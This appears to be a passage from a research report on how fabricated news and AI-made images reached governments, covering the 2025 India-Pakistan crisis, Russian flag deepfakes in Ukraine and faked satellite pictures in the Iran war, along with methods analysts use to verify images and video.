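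The picture probably caused the fall, since the timing fits and prices recovered quickly. Still, the S&P 500 fell by less than a fifth of a percent, which can happen on an ordinary morning. The item reached step 2, major media. Some traders may have acted on it, but no government is known to have done so.

### Why similar denials had different results

| Case | First denial | What a reader would find at the supposed source | Furthest step |
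|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | One day after the tweet | No such threat from Israel's defence ministry | 3 |
| Qatar | Within 45 minutes, according to Qatar | The false remarks, on the state agency's website | 3; 5 is plausible for the media ban |
| Ukraine | The same day | The false messages, on a real channel's ticker | 1 |
| Pentagon | Within about half an hour | No explosion, according to local officials | 2 |

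Qatar's denial came much faster than Israel's but had far less effect. One reason is that a correction is of little use to a government that benefits from the falsehood. Qatar's neighbours had wanted it to change its policies for years, whereas Pakistan had little to gain from a nuclear quarrel with Israel, and its own diplomats were soon criticising Asif.

The channel used to issue a denial also matters. Later that morning, more of the false material appeared on the Qatar News Agency's YouTube channel and on government Twitter feeds, so official accounts were contradicting the government's denials. In the Ukrainian case, hackers had also taken over a trusted channel, but Zelensky answered in person on video. A government preparing for this kind of attack should therefore decide in advance how it will issue a denial if its website and social media accounts are compromised, and tell foreign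 embassies where to look for it.

Israel's reply, though effective, came after the nuclear warning. A call from Asif's office to his own foreign ministry could have prevented it.

### What the public record leaves out

These four cases are a poor sample of the false items that reach governments, because all of them happened in public. If a Pakistani analyst had put the AWDnews story into a secret assessment, Israel would have had nothing to respond to, and reporters would probably never have heard of it. The invented football match in the Birmingham police report became known because outsiders examined the force and published what they found, which rarely happens with intelligence agencies.

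Leaks fill only part of the gap. The evidence about the UAE's discussion on 23 May comes from secret intelligence that US officials chose to describe to a newspaper, but they had less reason to reveal their own agencies' mistakes. An embarrassing public error such as Asif's, by contrast, attracts coverage around the world.

Successful checks are also missing from the public record, because an analyst who recognises an old video and discards it has no reason to tell anyone outside the agency. Their absence makes agencies look less reliable than they are, which counteracts the flattering effect of hidden errors. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, so the number of known cases is a very poor guide to how often agencies fail.

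The record probably also makes corrections look faster than they are, because it includes only falsehoods that somebody has exposed. Reuters found that Egypt's Electricity Ministry had cited Sudan Today, another site in the Iran-linked network, in a report. The cited material may have been accurate, since these sites mixed real news with false. But the ministry's reliance on a disguised source became known only because Reuters was tracing the whole network.

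### What AI was needed for

The two false reports that got furthest did not require AI. Anyone could have written the AWDnews story, and the Qatar operation depended on access to a state website. The automated accounts that Jones studied mostly reposted messages in bulk, which simple software can do.

AI made the imitation of Zelensky possible, but the ticker showed much the same message in plain text. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that the Pentagon picture had structural mistakes in the building and fence that are typical of AI images. A recycled photograph of another fire would not have had those mistakes.

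Two AI fakes from 2022 and 2023 are too few to show that such fakes are less dangerous, and forgers had much better tools by the India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025 and the 2026 Iran war. Better tools fix the poor quality that Scott-Railton saw as one of the surrender video's weaknesses. Even so, a leader can rebut a fake quickly as long as he is free to appear and people still believe his reply is real.

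## The India-Pakistan crisis of May 2025: how far the fabrications got

For four days in May 2025, India and Pakistan fired missiles and drones at each other while false reports of the fighting reached news channels, government accounts and at least one Indian minister. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so a mistaken belief could have been very dangerous. No public evidence shows that a false item entered an intelligence assessment or changed a military decision, but the records that could settle this are secret.

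### From the attack to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack, and Pakistan denied it. Over the next two days, both governments expelled each other's diplomats, India suspended a 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers, and Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft. This chronology comes mostly from *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026), a study for BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear risks.

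Early on 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that day. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) found evidence for up to four. Drone and missile attacks followed, although Pakistan denies attacking on 8 May. Early on 10 May India fired missiles at 11 Pakistani airbases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the National Command Authority, which controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck Indian bases in return. After American diplomacy and two calls between the countries' heads of military operations, a ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. Indian time the same day.

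False material appeared before the fighting began. A deepfake posted on 1 May showed President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India. One copy drew 793,300 views, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation. The Delhi fact-checker Uzair Rizvi said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May.

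Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, noticed that the early surge of fabrications came from Pakistani accounts. He thought Indian users felt less need to invent anything at first, because Indian officials had shown pictures of their strikes at press conferences, but this restraint lasted about a day.

### Invented victories on television

Late on 8 May, Indian news channels reported that India had destroyed Karachi port, attacked Lahore, captured Islamabad and forced Pakistan's prime minister to surrender. Some also reported a military coup, according to BOOM's *Operation Sindoor*. *How the Indian media's falsehoods impacted lives during its fighting with Pakistan* (Khandekar, 2025) reports that Times Now Navbharat claimed the Indian army was marching into Pakistan, and that ABP News and Zee News claimed Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was in detention. None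 of this happened. Clary found no evidence that any manned aircraft had crossed into the other country's airspace.

The Karachi story is the best documented. At about 11 p.m. Indian time on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X claimed that the entire port was "in ashes". The post drew 2 million views over the next four days, ISD found. To illustrate the story, another account used footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia, which drew 2.9 million views, and others used stock photographs of an Indian aircraft carrier firing a missile. ISD identified at least 10 Indian news channels that reported an attack on the port based on such posts.

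Several outlets illustrated the story with a picture of a 2023 naval drill, and Kiren Rijiju, a minister in India's national government, shared it on X. This detail comes from *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (CSOH), a think tank in Washington.

On 9 May the Karachi port's X account announced that an Indian strike had caused heavy damage, a post the port blamed on hackers. As in Qatar in 2017, anyone who checked the supposed source would have found the false claim there. By then an analyst could have listed ten channels, a minister and the port as confirming the strike. A witness in Karachi would have been better evidence than all of them, because the channels were repeating social media and the port's announcement was false.

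The coup story may have started inside the Indian state. The Washington Post reported that shortly after midnight on 9 May an Indian journalist received a WhatsApp message from Prasar Bharati, the state-owned broadcaster, saying that Munir was under arrest and a coup was under way. The broadcaster says it investigated and found that nobody had sent such a message (Storyboard18, *Prasar Bharati rebuts Washington Post's false coup claim, demands apology*).

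Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) reports that an unnamed Indian security official told the Post that spreading misinformation was a deliberate tactic and that it had backfired. The Post also described unverified "leaks" passing from government-affiliated WhatsApp groups to news anchors. One anonymous official's account doesn't establish that this was policy. But if he is even partly right, one official could plant a story with a news channel, and another, unaware of this, could see it on television and take it for outside confirmation.

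Some of the people spreading these stories were open about doing so whether or not they were true. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes a post by The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian outlet with some 459,000 followers on X: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Pakistani accounts also fabricated reports of drone strikes on an Indian military post and attacks on civilians at an Indian airbase.

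Jacob has a less sinister explanation for the channels' behaviour. He told the Reuters Institute that they were under pressure from huge audiences and may have been unhappy with how little the government was telling them. Editors used to check news before it aired, but many anchors now read out what arrives on their own phones. A post broadcast this way carries the channel's name but is no more reliable than it was before.

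### Old footage, video games and AI

Most of the false pictures were real pictures of other events. Channels including Aaj Tak and ABP News presented footage of Israeli strikes on Gaza in October 2023 as Indian strikes on Pakistan. India's ruling party, the BJP, shared a montage of supposed Indian strikes that showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase. Both examples are from BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025).

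Two other items on BOOM's list used false pictures of events that probably happened. A video said to show damage at Nur Khan airbase came from Khartoum airport in Sudan, but India did strike Nur Khan. Pictures said to show two downed Indian Rafale jets were of crashes in 2021 and 2024, but a Washington Post investigation that Clary cites identified the wreckage of a Rafale in India. An analyst who exposed those pictures and concluded that India had lost no aircraft would have been wrong.

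The Indian government made that mistake easier. It neither confirmed nor denied the losses until June. It also blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about 24 hours, until the site took down an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down a French-made jet. Around the same time it ordered X to block some 8,000 accounts within India. Restrictions like these remove true reports along with false ones.

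Some of the supposed combat imagery came from video games. On 8 May an official Pakistani government account threatened a "befitting reply" in a video that included a clip from Arma 3, and the post had drawn 2.4 million views by the time of ISD's study. On the Indian side, a flight-simulator clip of Pakistani jets falling from the sky drew 2.2 million views. BBC Verify traced photographs of a supposed Pakistani operation against Indian airbases to another game, Battlefield 3, according to EBU Spotlight's *Operation Sindoor drives misinformation online, world leaders targeted in 'cocaine train' claims*.

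AI-made items were fewer, but some were widely viewed. One deepfake showed the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two jets. Others showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, apologising to Pakistan. An AI image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins reached 9.6 million views on a single post, the highest figure in the CSOH study.

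The only measured share of AI-made material comes from BOOM's fact-checks. Of the 101 it published in May 2025, 13 (about 13 percent) concerned AI-made material and 64 percent concerned old or unrelated material. BOOM does not give the AI share for the 69 that were about the conflict, but it could be at most 19 percent, which assumes all 13 AI items were among them.

Even this share covers only the items one organisation chose to check. A fact-checker may prefer deepfakes because readers find them interesting, or avoid them because they take longer to analyse. The share also gives every item equal weight, however many people saw it. The stadium image alone had more views than the Karachi post, the Philadelphia footage and the Pakistani government's video combined.

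### Views and labels

The CSOH researchers started from claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, searched for related hashtags and keywords, and collected 1,200 posts on several platforms. Of the 437 posts they examined on X, 179 (41 percent) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17 percent) carried a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate.

*Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study by Khan, Khan and colleagues for the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) in Pakistan, gives a second count of about 1,100 posts, most of them from Indian accounts. It does not independently confirm the first count, because CSOH supplied DRF's data from India. DRF also counted hate speech along with falsehoods, and collected material until December 2025. Neither sample is random, so the two studies cannot show what share of all posts was false or which country produced more false posts.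 Neither study reports what share of its posts involved AI overall.

Notes were added erratically, which the average of 17 percent does not show. ISD found that the Philadelphia footage received a note within 40 minutes, while the original Karachi post never received one. The Pakistani government's video went without one for more than 20 hours. A picture of a crashed Indian jet had a note within 10 minutes, but the note was gone by 27 May. The Trump deepfake had a note in less than a day, but the two most popular copies of the Chaudhry deepfake had none. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the fake harder to confirm.

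An analyst can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing label. The fakes that matter most in a regional crisis may feature generals and spokesmen whom few outsiders would recognise, and such fakes are the least likely to be labelled.

When DRF published its study, about a year after the crisis, every post on X it had documented from April and May 2025 was still online, though most of the TikTok videos were gone. Someone who searches X for the history of the crisis will find many of the original falsehoods, mostly without corrections.

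### Places on the reach scale

| Item | Kind | Furthest step with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi stadium in ruins | AI image | 1, with 9.6 million views on one post |
| Gaza strikes shown as Indian strikes | Recycled footage | 2, several Indian channels |
| Chaudhry admits losing two jets | Deepfake | 2, an Indian channel shared it |
| Coup in Pakistan | Invented report | 2; 3 if the state broadcaster did send the message |
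| Destruction of Karachi port | Invented report with recycled pictures | 3, an Indian minister |
| Threat illustrated with Arma 3 | Video-game footage | 3, a Pakistani government account |
| Indian spokeswoman's statement, cut short | Altered video | 3, a Pakistani army briefing |
| Daily Telegraph page | Fabricated, probably with AI | 3, Pakistan's foreign minister, after the ceasefire |

Step 3 includes both officials who were deceived and officials who deceived others, and the two call for different responses. BOOM (2025) checked the army briefing and found that its video left out key parts of what the Indian spokeswoman, Vyomika Singh, had said. Whoever cut that video presumably knew what was missing. Rijiju may have believed the Karachi story. The game footage could have been a trick or a careless choice by whoever edited the video it appeared in.

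The false Telegraph page comes closest to showing that a fabrication could reach a decision-maker. Ishaq Dar's Senate speech came five days after the ceasefire, so it is not evidence that the page influenced the fighting. But Dar had helped to arrange that ceasefire, and on 10 May, while missiles were still being fired, he was pressing for talks with India through Pakistan's mission in New Delhi. Nothing suggests that a similar fabrication would have been less likely to reach him then.

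The page was also a poor fake. Its text included "Aur Force" and "praized", and the price was wrong for a Saturday edition, according to Geo Fact Check's *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Full Fact found that the newspaper's web address was misspelt. These flaws did not stop Dar from citing the page, though he may have seen only the headline.

General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said the armed forces spent about 15 percent of their time during the operation countering fake news, according to a Times of India report of 1 June 2025. That would be about 13 of the roughly 88 hours of fighting. It is unclear whose time he meant or how anyone measured it, and losing that much of a press officer's time would matter much less than losing a commander's.

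The figure does not belong at step 5, because the forces were countering these claims knowing, or at least suspecting, that they were false. An adversary can take up a force's time in this way without deceiving anyone, and a count of mistaken decisions would not include that time.

### Could the false reports have widened the war?

Wan (2026) gives the more alarming of two recent readings of the crisis in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Wan writes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly including direct nuclear confrontation.

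Wan's evidence is that mainstream outlets on both sides broadcast AI-made stories of military success, and that India's forces devoted substantial resources to countering them. Neither point shows that a commander believed a false report. Wan also warns that similar efforts could "more successfully" obscure the battlefield in future, which implies that these had limited success. BOOM's count makes his emphasis on AI doubtful. The Karachi story, for example, spread with images of a plane crash, stock photographs and a picture of a naval drill.

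McClafferty studied how the crisis escalated, using speeches, press reports and 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. McClafferty uses three categories of escalation from RAND, an American research organisation. Deliberate escalation means knowingly crossing a threshold to gain an advantage. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts intentionally but the other finds the act more threatening than the first side expected. Accidental escalation results from something nobody planned, such as a technical failure or a misidentified target.

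McClafferty finds that the escalation was primarily deliberate. India chose to suspend the Indus treaty and to fire missiles deep into Pakistan, and Pakistan chose to hit Indian military bases in reply. Clary reaches a similar view from the military record, writing that both sides tried to calibrate their actions, though each sometimes surprised the other.

McClafferty's study describes disinformation as playing a critical role as a potential accelerant of inadvertent escalation, and cites eight interviewees on how hard the flood of contradictory reports made it to tell authentic sources from unreliable ones. But by the study's definitions, neither inadvertent nor accidental escalation occurred. The most significant risk of inadvertent escalation came from the strike on Nur Khan. Former Indian officers said that India had not meant it as an attack on nuclear facilities, while Pakistan could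 have taken it as a threat to destroy its nuclear command. That danger came from a real missile and would have existed even without false posts.

McClafferty considers only physical accidents, such as a drone crashing across the border or a repeat of March 2022, when India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake in peacetime. The study does not connect disinformation to these accidents, but a false report may do the most harm by changing how people interpret a real event. Suppose a missile launched by mistake had landed in Pakistan on the night of 8 May, while Indian channels were announcing an invasion. A Pakistani officer with a few minutes to decide would have seen news consistent with a deliberate attack, and because that news came from India's own television, an Indian denial would have been harder to believe.

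The interviews have weaknesses. Former officials may not know what serving leaders read that week. People on both sides also have reason to say their government was in control, since admitting that a false post influenced a missile strike would be humiliating. So the study could understate the role of false reports, though it seems unlikely to have missed a large role on both sides.

The television stories of 8 May came too late to influence India's first strikes, but they aired about a day before its strikes on the airbases, the largest step of the crisis. They could have influenced the decision to strike the airbases even if no leader believed them, because a government may find it harder to hold back when its public thinks it is winning. However, any such pressure did not stop India from accepting a ceasefire about 15 hours after those strikes began, even though Indian channels had told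 viewers that Islamabad had fallen.

Others make stronger claims than Wan. Khan and colleagues at CSOH write that the false material contributed to real-world escalation, and Khan and colleagues at DRF write that disinformation has brought the two states "to the edge of miscalculation". Neither team studied how the governments made decisions, and the DRF team states that it did not measure effects on public opinion. The DRF study's main example is a rumour of a radiation leak at Kirana Hills in Pakistan. The CSOH team detected a coordinated campaign on the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, about a leak.

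The evidence supports McClafferty's reading better than Wan's. The mix of false reports, real missiles and little time was dangerous enough that what Wan describes could have happened, but the evidence does not show that it could "easily" have happened.

### What the case shows about each route

The news route carried more false material than any other. That night, at least ten channels took the story of a strike on Karachi from social media without doing the checks that people normally trust newsrooms to do. An official press summary that counted the channels reporting the strike would have made the story look better supported each time another channel repeated it.

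False items reached senior people in both governments. Dar in Pakistan and Rijiju in India each passed one on, though how either item reached them is unknown. Specialists struggled too. In *A Live-Streamed Crisis*, Neog, the director of a security institute in India, describes repeatedly asking herself how she could know what was real. She relied only on official Indian briefings, while watching what Pakistan's establishment was putting out. This was a sensible defence against the invented victories, but she would not have learned about the lost jets from Indian briefings.

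No public evidence shows that a false item travelled the intelligence route, though mistakes there usually stay secret. One reason to expect that analysts caught the invented victories is that both governments could easily check them. India's navy knew that it had not attacked Karachi, and Pakistan could look at the port. Similarly, the Indian Air Force only had to locate its pilot Shivangi Singh to disprove the story, popular in Pakistan, that she was a prisoner.

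The coup story was more dangerous because India could not check it by asking its own forces. If India's leaders had believed that Munir was under arrest, they might have expected a weaker response to the next strike, or worried about who controlled the nuclear weapons. India could have checked with Washington, which knew that Munir was still in his post because the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to him on 9 May and again the next morning. It is not known whether anyone in Delhi asked.

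The most consequential warning of the crisis also came by the foreign route. On 9 May the United States received intelligence suggesting that India had launched a BrahMos missile at Pakistan, and Vice President JD Vance called Modi that evening to urge him to talk to Pakistan. No public evidence suggests that the intelligence came from a false post. The intelligence was also plausible, since debris cited by Clary indicates that India had used the same type of missile on 7 May.

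Foreign governments would have found statements by Pakistani officials the hardest to interpret. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. A few hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, denied that any meeting was scheduled. Asif had issued a nuclear warning in 2016 in response to a fabricated Israeli threat. Pakistan may have planned a meeting and then dropped it, or it may have meant the announcement only as a signal. Verifying images would not settle the question, because the doubt is about what a government intends.

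Only the two governments' records could show whether a false item got past step 3. India's would include the assessments and press summaries that ministers received from 8 to 10 May, and the recorded reasons for striking the airbases. If a summary reported the coup as fact, that would be step 4. Pakistan's most useful records would be the army's orders from the same nights. If a unit moved to meet an invasion it had learned of from Indian television, that would be a clear case of step 5.

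Records of items that analysts rejected would be just as valuable. If an Indian analyst marked the coup story as false at 1 a.m. and ministers did not hear that until 9 a.m., the checking worked but the warning took eight hours to reach them. Interviews are unlikely to recover these times, because few people remember when they stopped believing something.

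## Checking images, video and satellite pictures

Most of the false pictures in the India-Pakistan crisis were real pictures of other events, which a search for older copies can expose in minutes. That search is little help with a new AI fabrication, because no older copy exists. The analyst has to check whether the scene matches the place, the time and what other people recorded. The two kinds often appear together. Summers (2026) reported in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* that the Australian service AAP FactCheck found numerous examples of both in the first days of the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran.

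### The procedure in order

The analyst first saves the item, because posts and whole accounts disappear. The analyst keeps the file, its web address, the account name, the caption and the time of collection. A screenshot is a poor substitute for a video file, because a flaw that reveals a fake may last only a second. It also helps to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone later alters the file. This record shows what the analyst collected and when, but not whether it is true.

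The analyst next looks for the earliest copy, using a reverse image search to find online matches to a picture. For a video, the analyst searches several frames. Early copies are usually sharper and longer than later ones, and the original caption may contain a more modest claim. The earliest copy found is not always the first one posted, because search engines cover Telegram channels and private groups poorly.

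The next step is to check the uploader. An account's age, location and past posts suggest whether its owner could have filmed the event, and someone who did film it can usually send the original file and the shots taken just before and after. During the Iran war, an account on X posted satellite pictures under the name and logo of MizarVision, a real company in Shanghai. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reports that the company publishes only on two Chinese platforms and had already said that any such account was an impostor.

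A source's bad record is a reason to check its material more closely. In a clip of 15 November 2026, a Russian military blogger claimed an artillery strike in the Ukrainian town of Druzhkivka and credited it to Russia's 3rd Army Corps. Katola (2026) wrote in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that researchers had already linked that unit to suspected AI fakes. But unreliable people sometimes post genuine material, so the uploader's identity cannot establish whether a clip is real.

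Besides tracing how a copy spread, the analyst searches for older versions of the same scene, including cropped or mirrored copies and copies with different captions. In September 2026, Russia's defence ministry published 2025 footage from villages that Ukraine had just retaken and presented it as current, according to NV's *Russia publishes old videos to deny Ukrainian liberation of frontline settlements* (2026). One copy dated before the claimed event is enough to reject such a clip. Finding no older copy proves very little, because neither a new fabrication nor a genuine new video would have one.

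Geolocation means working out where a picture was taken by matching fixed features, such as road bends, roof shapes and hills, to satellite images or photographs of a known place. Sound can also help, because it travels about 340 metres a second. If the bang in a video comes six seconds after the flash, the explosion was about two kilometres from the camera. A match establishes that the background is the place in question, but not that the people, smoke or wreckage in front of it were ever there.

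Chronolocation, or working out when an image was taken, usually begins with shadows. On level ground, an object's height divided by the length of its shadow is the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, and almanacs give that angle for any place, date and hour. In north-eastern Ukraine, the midday sun is about 59 degrees above the horizon in late July and 21 degrees in late January, so a six-metre pole casts a midday shadow of about 3.6 metres in July and 15 metres in January. Shadow length could reveal that a video posted as July footage was filmed in January, but not that it was filmed in mid-May, because the midday sun is equally high on dates equally far from the June solstice.

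Weather records can rule out some dates, though showers are often too local to appear in them. Visible damage is more useful for dating footage. If a bridge collapsed on 3 May, a video showing it intact must have been filmed before the collapse.

The next step is to compare footage from other angles. Thousands of people can see a burning port, and some of them will film it. Videos from different positions should be consistent in the smoke, the light and the order of events. After Russian channels posted a clip as proof that Russia had taken Mohrytsia, a village in Ukraine's Sumy region, a Ukrainian brigade responded with its own video from one of the streets. *Mohrytsia against an AI fake*, from the Russian-language site Komandiry Provala, describes the exchange. The brigade also had an interest in the outcome, so its video needed the same checks, especially of its date.

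Analysts can also compare footage with ordinary photographs of the same object. PolitiFact (2026) examined a video that supposedly showed the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln after Iran had sunk it, and found that the deck lines did not match those in news photographs of the ship.

The last step is to look for a physical trace. NASA publishes a map of hot spots detected by satellite, usually within about three hours of a pass. A large port fire should appear on it, but the satellites can miss a brief fire or one under cloud, and a hot spot does not show what started the fire. Seismometers detect large explosions, such as the one at Beirut's port in 2020, which registered at magnitude 3.3, but they will usually miss a drone strike unless they are close to it. A later satellite picture is often the best evidence, provided the event left marks visible from above.

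### A flag in Bilyi Kolodyaz

*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) examines a kind of fake that passes several of these checks. Bern, who works for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation that maps the war, studied 35 videos from June to August 2026 that ISW suspected were altered with AI. Most showed Russian soldiers with flags in Ukrainian towns and villages. Ukraine still held most of those places on 31 August.

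One of the videos appeared on 27 July on a pro-Russian Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers. It seemed to be drone footage of a soldier holding a Russian flag in Bilyi Kolodyaz, a settlement in the Kharkiv region. In the caption, the channel named the battalion and regiment that had supposedly finished capturing the settlement, citing its "own sources".

The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* describes how volunteers checked the clip. GeoConfirmed, a group that geolocates war footage, matched it to the edge of the real Bilyi Kolodyaz. An analyst who checked only the location would have had a named unit at confirmed coordinates. But partway through the clip, the soldier and then the flag disappear for no visible reason. GeoConfirmed concluded that someone had added the soldier to footage from a reconnaissance drone. Another researcher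 compared the scene with a satellite image and found that the soldier would have been about three metres wide.

These flaws show that the soldier was fake, but not who held the settlement, so the investigators needed evidence from outside the clip. DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front, showed Bilyi Kolodyaz fully under Ukrainian control, and Ukraine's General Staff later reported that Russian forces were stuck 10 kilometres away. Both sources are Ukrainian, which is a weakness, but mappers who support opposite sides tend to agree about the wider front. Vladimir Putin claimed that Russia gained 1,301 square kilometres in September. A pro-Russian mapping project put the figure at 177 and ISW at 176 before subtracting losses, according to *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War* by the pro-Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

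The check took about a day, judging by a rebuttal Bern cites from the Ukrainian army's news site, dated 28 July, the day after the clip appeared. She does not record how long anyone spent on it. Most of that day may have gone on noticing the clip and writing about it, since watching it to the end and looking at a map of the front takes minutes.

Despite the rebuttal, Russia's defence ministry announced a week after the clip that it had taken Bilyi Kolodyaz, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. On 5 August, Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman, was still denying it. *A soldier waves a flag in Bilyi Kolodyaz, then the flag waves the soldier* (objectiv.tv, 2026) reports him saying that false claims had become so frequent that his own colleagues had begun asking him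 whether there was some truth in them. A foreign analyst further from the front who sees the same claim repeatedly is at least as likely to start wondering whether it is true. The Russians were still trying to get near the settlement in September, objectiv.tv reported.

Even a genuine flag video would not have proved the capture. Before AI versions appeared, small Russian groups slipped between Ukrainian positions, unfurled a flag for a drone camera and then fled or died. The Institute for the Study of War now maps such infiltrations separately from ground that Russia controls. Verifying a video can show that a soldier stood in a town, but not that his army holds it, which is usually what a leader wants to know.

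Other clips had similar flaws. In one from Khrystoforivka, the flag opens by itself although there is no wind, and the soldier vanishes starting with his head. In another, from Dobropillya, the flag is suddenly attached to the pole by a different edge. Ruslan Leviev, who leads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, said neither compression nor a faulty camera could explain that.

Detection software rated at least 10 of ISW's 35 videos, with high confidence, as altered. The rest are only suspected of being altered, but ISW thinks the true total may be much higher than 35.

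Bern calls the videos part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable, but her ISW colleague Daniel Mealie told the Financial Times that individual combat units were making them on their own initiative. Both could be right, because the defence ministry reposted several of them.

The units may also be deceiving their own commanders. In July a pro-war Russian channel described an officer who hid lost ground by sending his superiors flag videos, until they noticed a soldier whose feet did not touch the ground. A source told the Financial Times that after false reports of captures, headquarters issue new orders that assume Russian troops hold places they have left. If that is true, falsehoods have changed actions inside the Russian army, which is step 5 of the reach scale. But the evidence is one anonymous account of false reports in general.

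At least one disputed claim of a town's capture also reached a leader directly from a foreign counterpart. On 3 and 4 July, Russian sources posted at least four suspect videos of soldiers waving flags in Kostyantynivka. On 4 July, Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with President Trump, according to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov, whom Bern cites. Analysts cannot check a claim made in such a call before the other leader hears it, though there is no sign that Trump saw the videos or acted on the claim.

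### Satellite images

Editing a satellite image takes no more skill than editing any other photograph, and few viewers know what a real one should look like. Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, told DW that the difficulty of taking satellite images does not make them hard to fake, though many people assume it does.

Early in the Iran war, the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that a drone had supposedly destroyed. The post drew more than 950,000 views. DW found that the "before" picture showed a US naval base in Bahrain and matched a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, down to the position of every vehicle. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same scene, as Chopra (2026) also reported in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*.

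Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and genuine pictures from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. An analyst who rejected the Tehran Times picture but reported that the base was unharmed would still have been wrong. Analysts could have made the same mistake in 2025 with the false pictures of Sudan and the real strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase.

The false MizarVision account used a cruder method. It posted a black-and-white picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in which all the plumes of smoke were at nearly the same stage, which suggests that someone copied one plume several times. The oil tanks underneath were real. Another picture, of burning Qatari oil fields, still carried the watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model. Watermarks and copied plumes are easy to remove, so checks that rely on spotting them will soon stop working.

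The better remedy is to check the provider's archive instead of relying on the posted picture. A real satellite image was taken by a particular satellite at a particular date and time, so the company that took it can find the original. If the post names a company, the analyst looks up the scene or asks the company for it. If the post doesn't name one, the analyst can look for an older image that a forger may have started from, as DW did with the Bahrain base.

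A second provider is useful when the first will not help or has a stake in the answer. In May 2026 the Washington Post geolocated 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against pictures from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme. The Post documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, according to Kelevitch (2026) in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Discarding everything from Iranian state media because of the Tehran Times fake would have excluded this evidence.

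Each pixel in Sentinel-2's sharpest pictures covers a ten-metre square of ground, so the pictures can confirm that a warehouse burned down but might not show a hole in a radar dome.

Analysts should also check any screenshot of Google Earth by finding the same scene in the archive. A screenshot alone is no more reliable than any other posted picture. In July 2026 Google briefly added an AI image generator to Google Earth, and users produced false pictures of military sites before the company reversed the change.

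### Limits on commercial images

These remedies depend on satellite companies releasing their pictures, which they often did not do during the Iran war. Planet Labs lengthened its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reported that in early April the company stopped releasing images of the Middle East altogether at the US government's request. Its competitor Vantor limited who could use its images but denied that the government had asked it to.

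The block ended at the start of July, when Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, covering damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to Kener's *250,000 images show the scale of destruction in Iran* (2026). Euronews reported that by the end of November companies were again withholding images at the US government's request. NEWSru.co.il's *Commercial satellite companies restrict imaging of the Middle East* (2026) explains that American officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using the pictures to target US bases. An agency therefore cannot assume that the archive it used last month will be open in the next crisis.

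The fear about targeting is reasonable, but the limits also make false official statements harder to challenge. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing about 175 people. President Trump denied that the US was involved. Journalists used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school, and identified the missile in a video as probably an American Tomahawk. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion. A two-week delay in releasing the images would have left the denial unchallenged for longer.

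Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that a delay in getting images mainly reduces how certain his team can be early on. Older images still help the team locate videos and map terrain, but they cannot show whether a strike happened last night.

DW suggests that fabrications take the place of real images when those disappear. That is plausible, but fakes were already common before the tightest limits. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-made images and videos in the war's first two weeks, which was weeks before Planet's complete block. Some AI images reached three leading German publications, Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, through an Iranian agency network. The slower checking is better documented than any increase in fakes.

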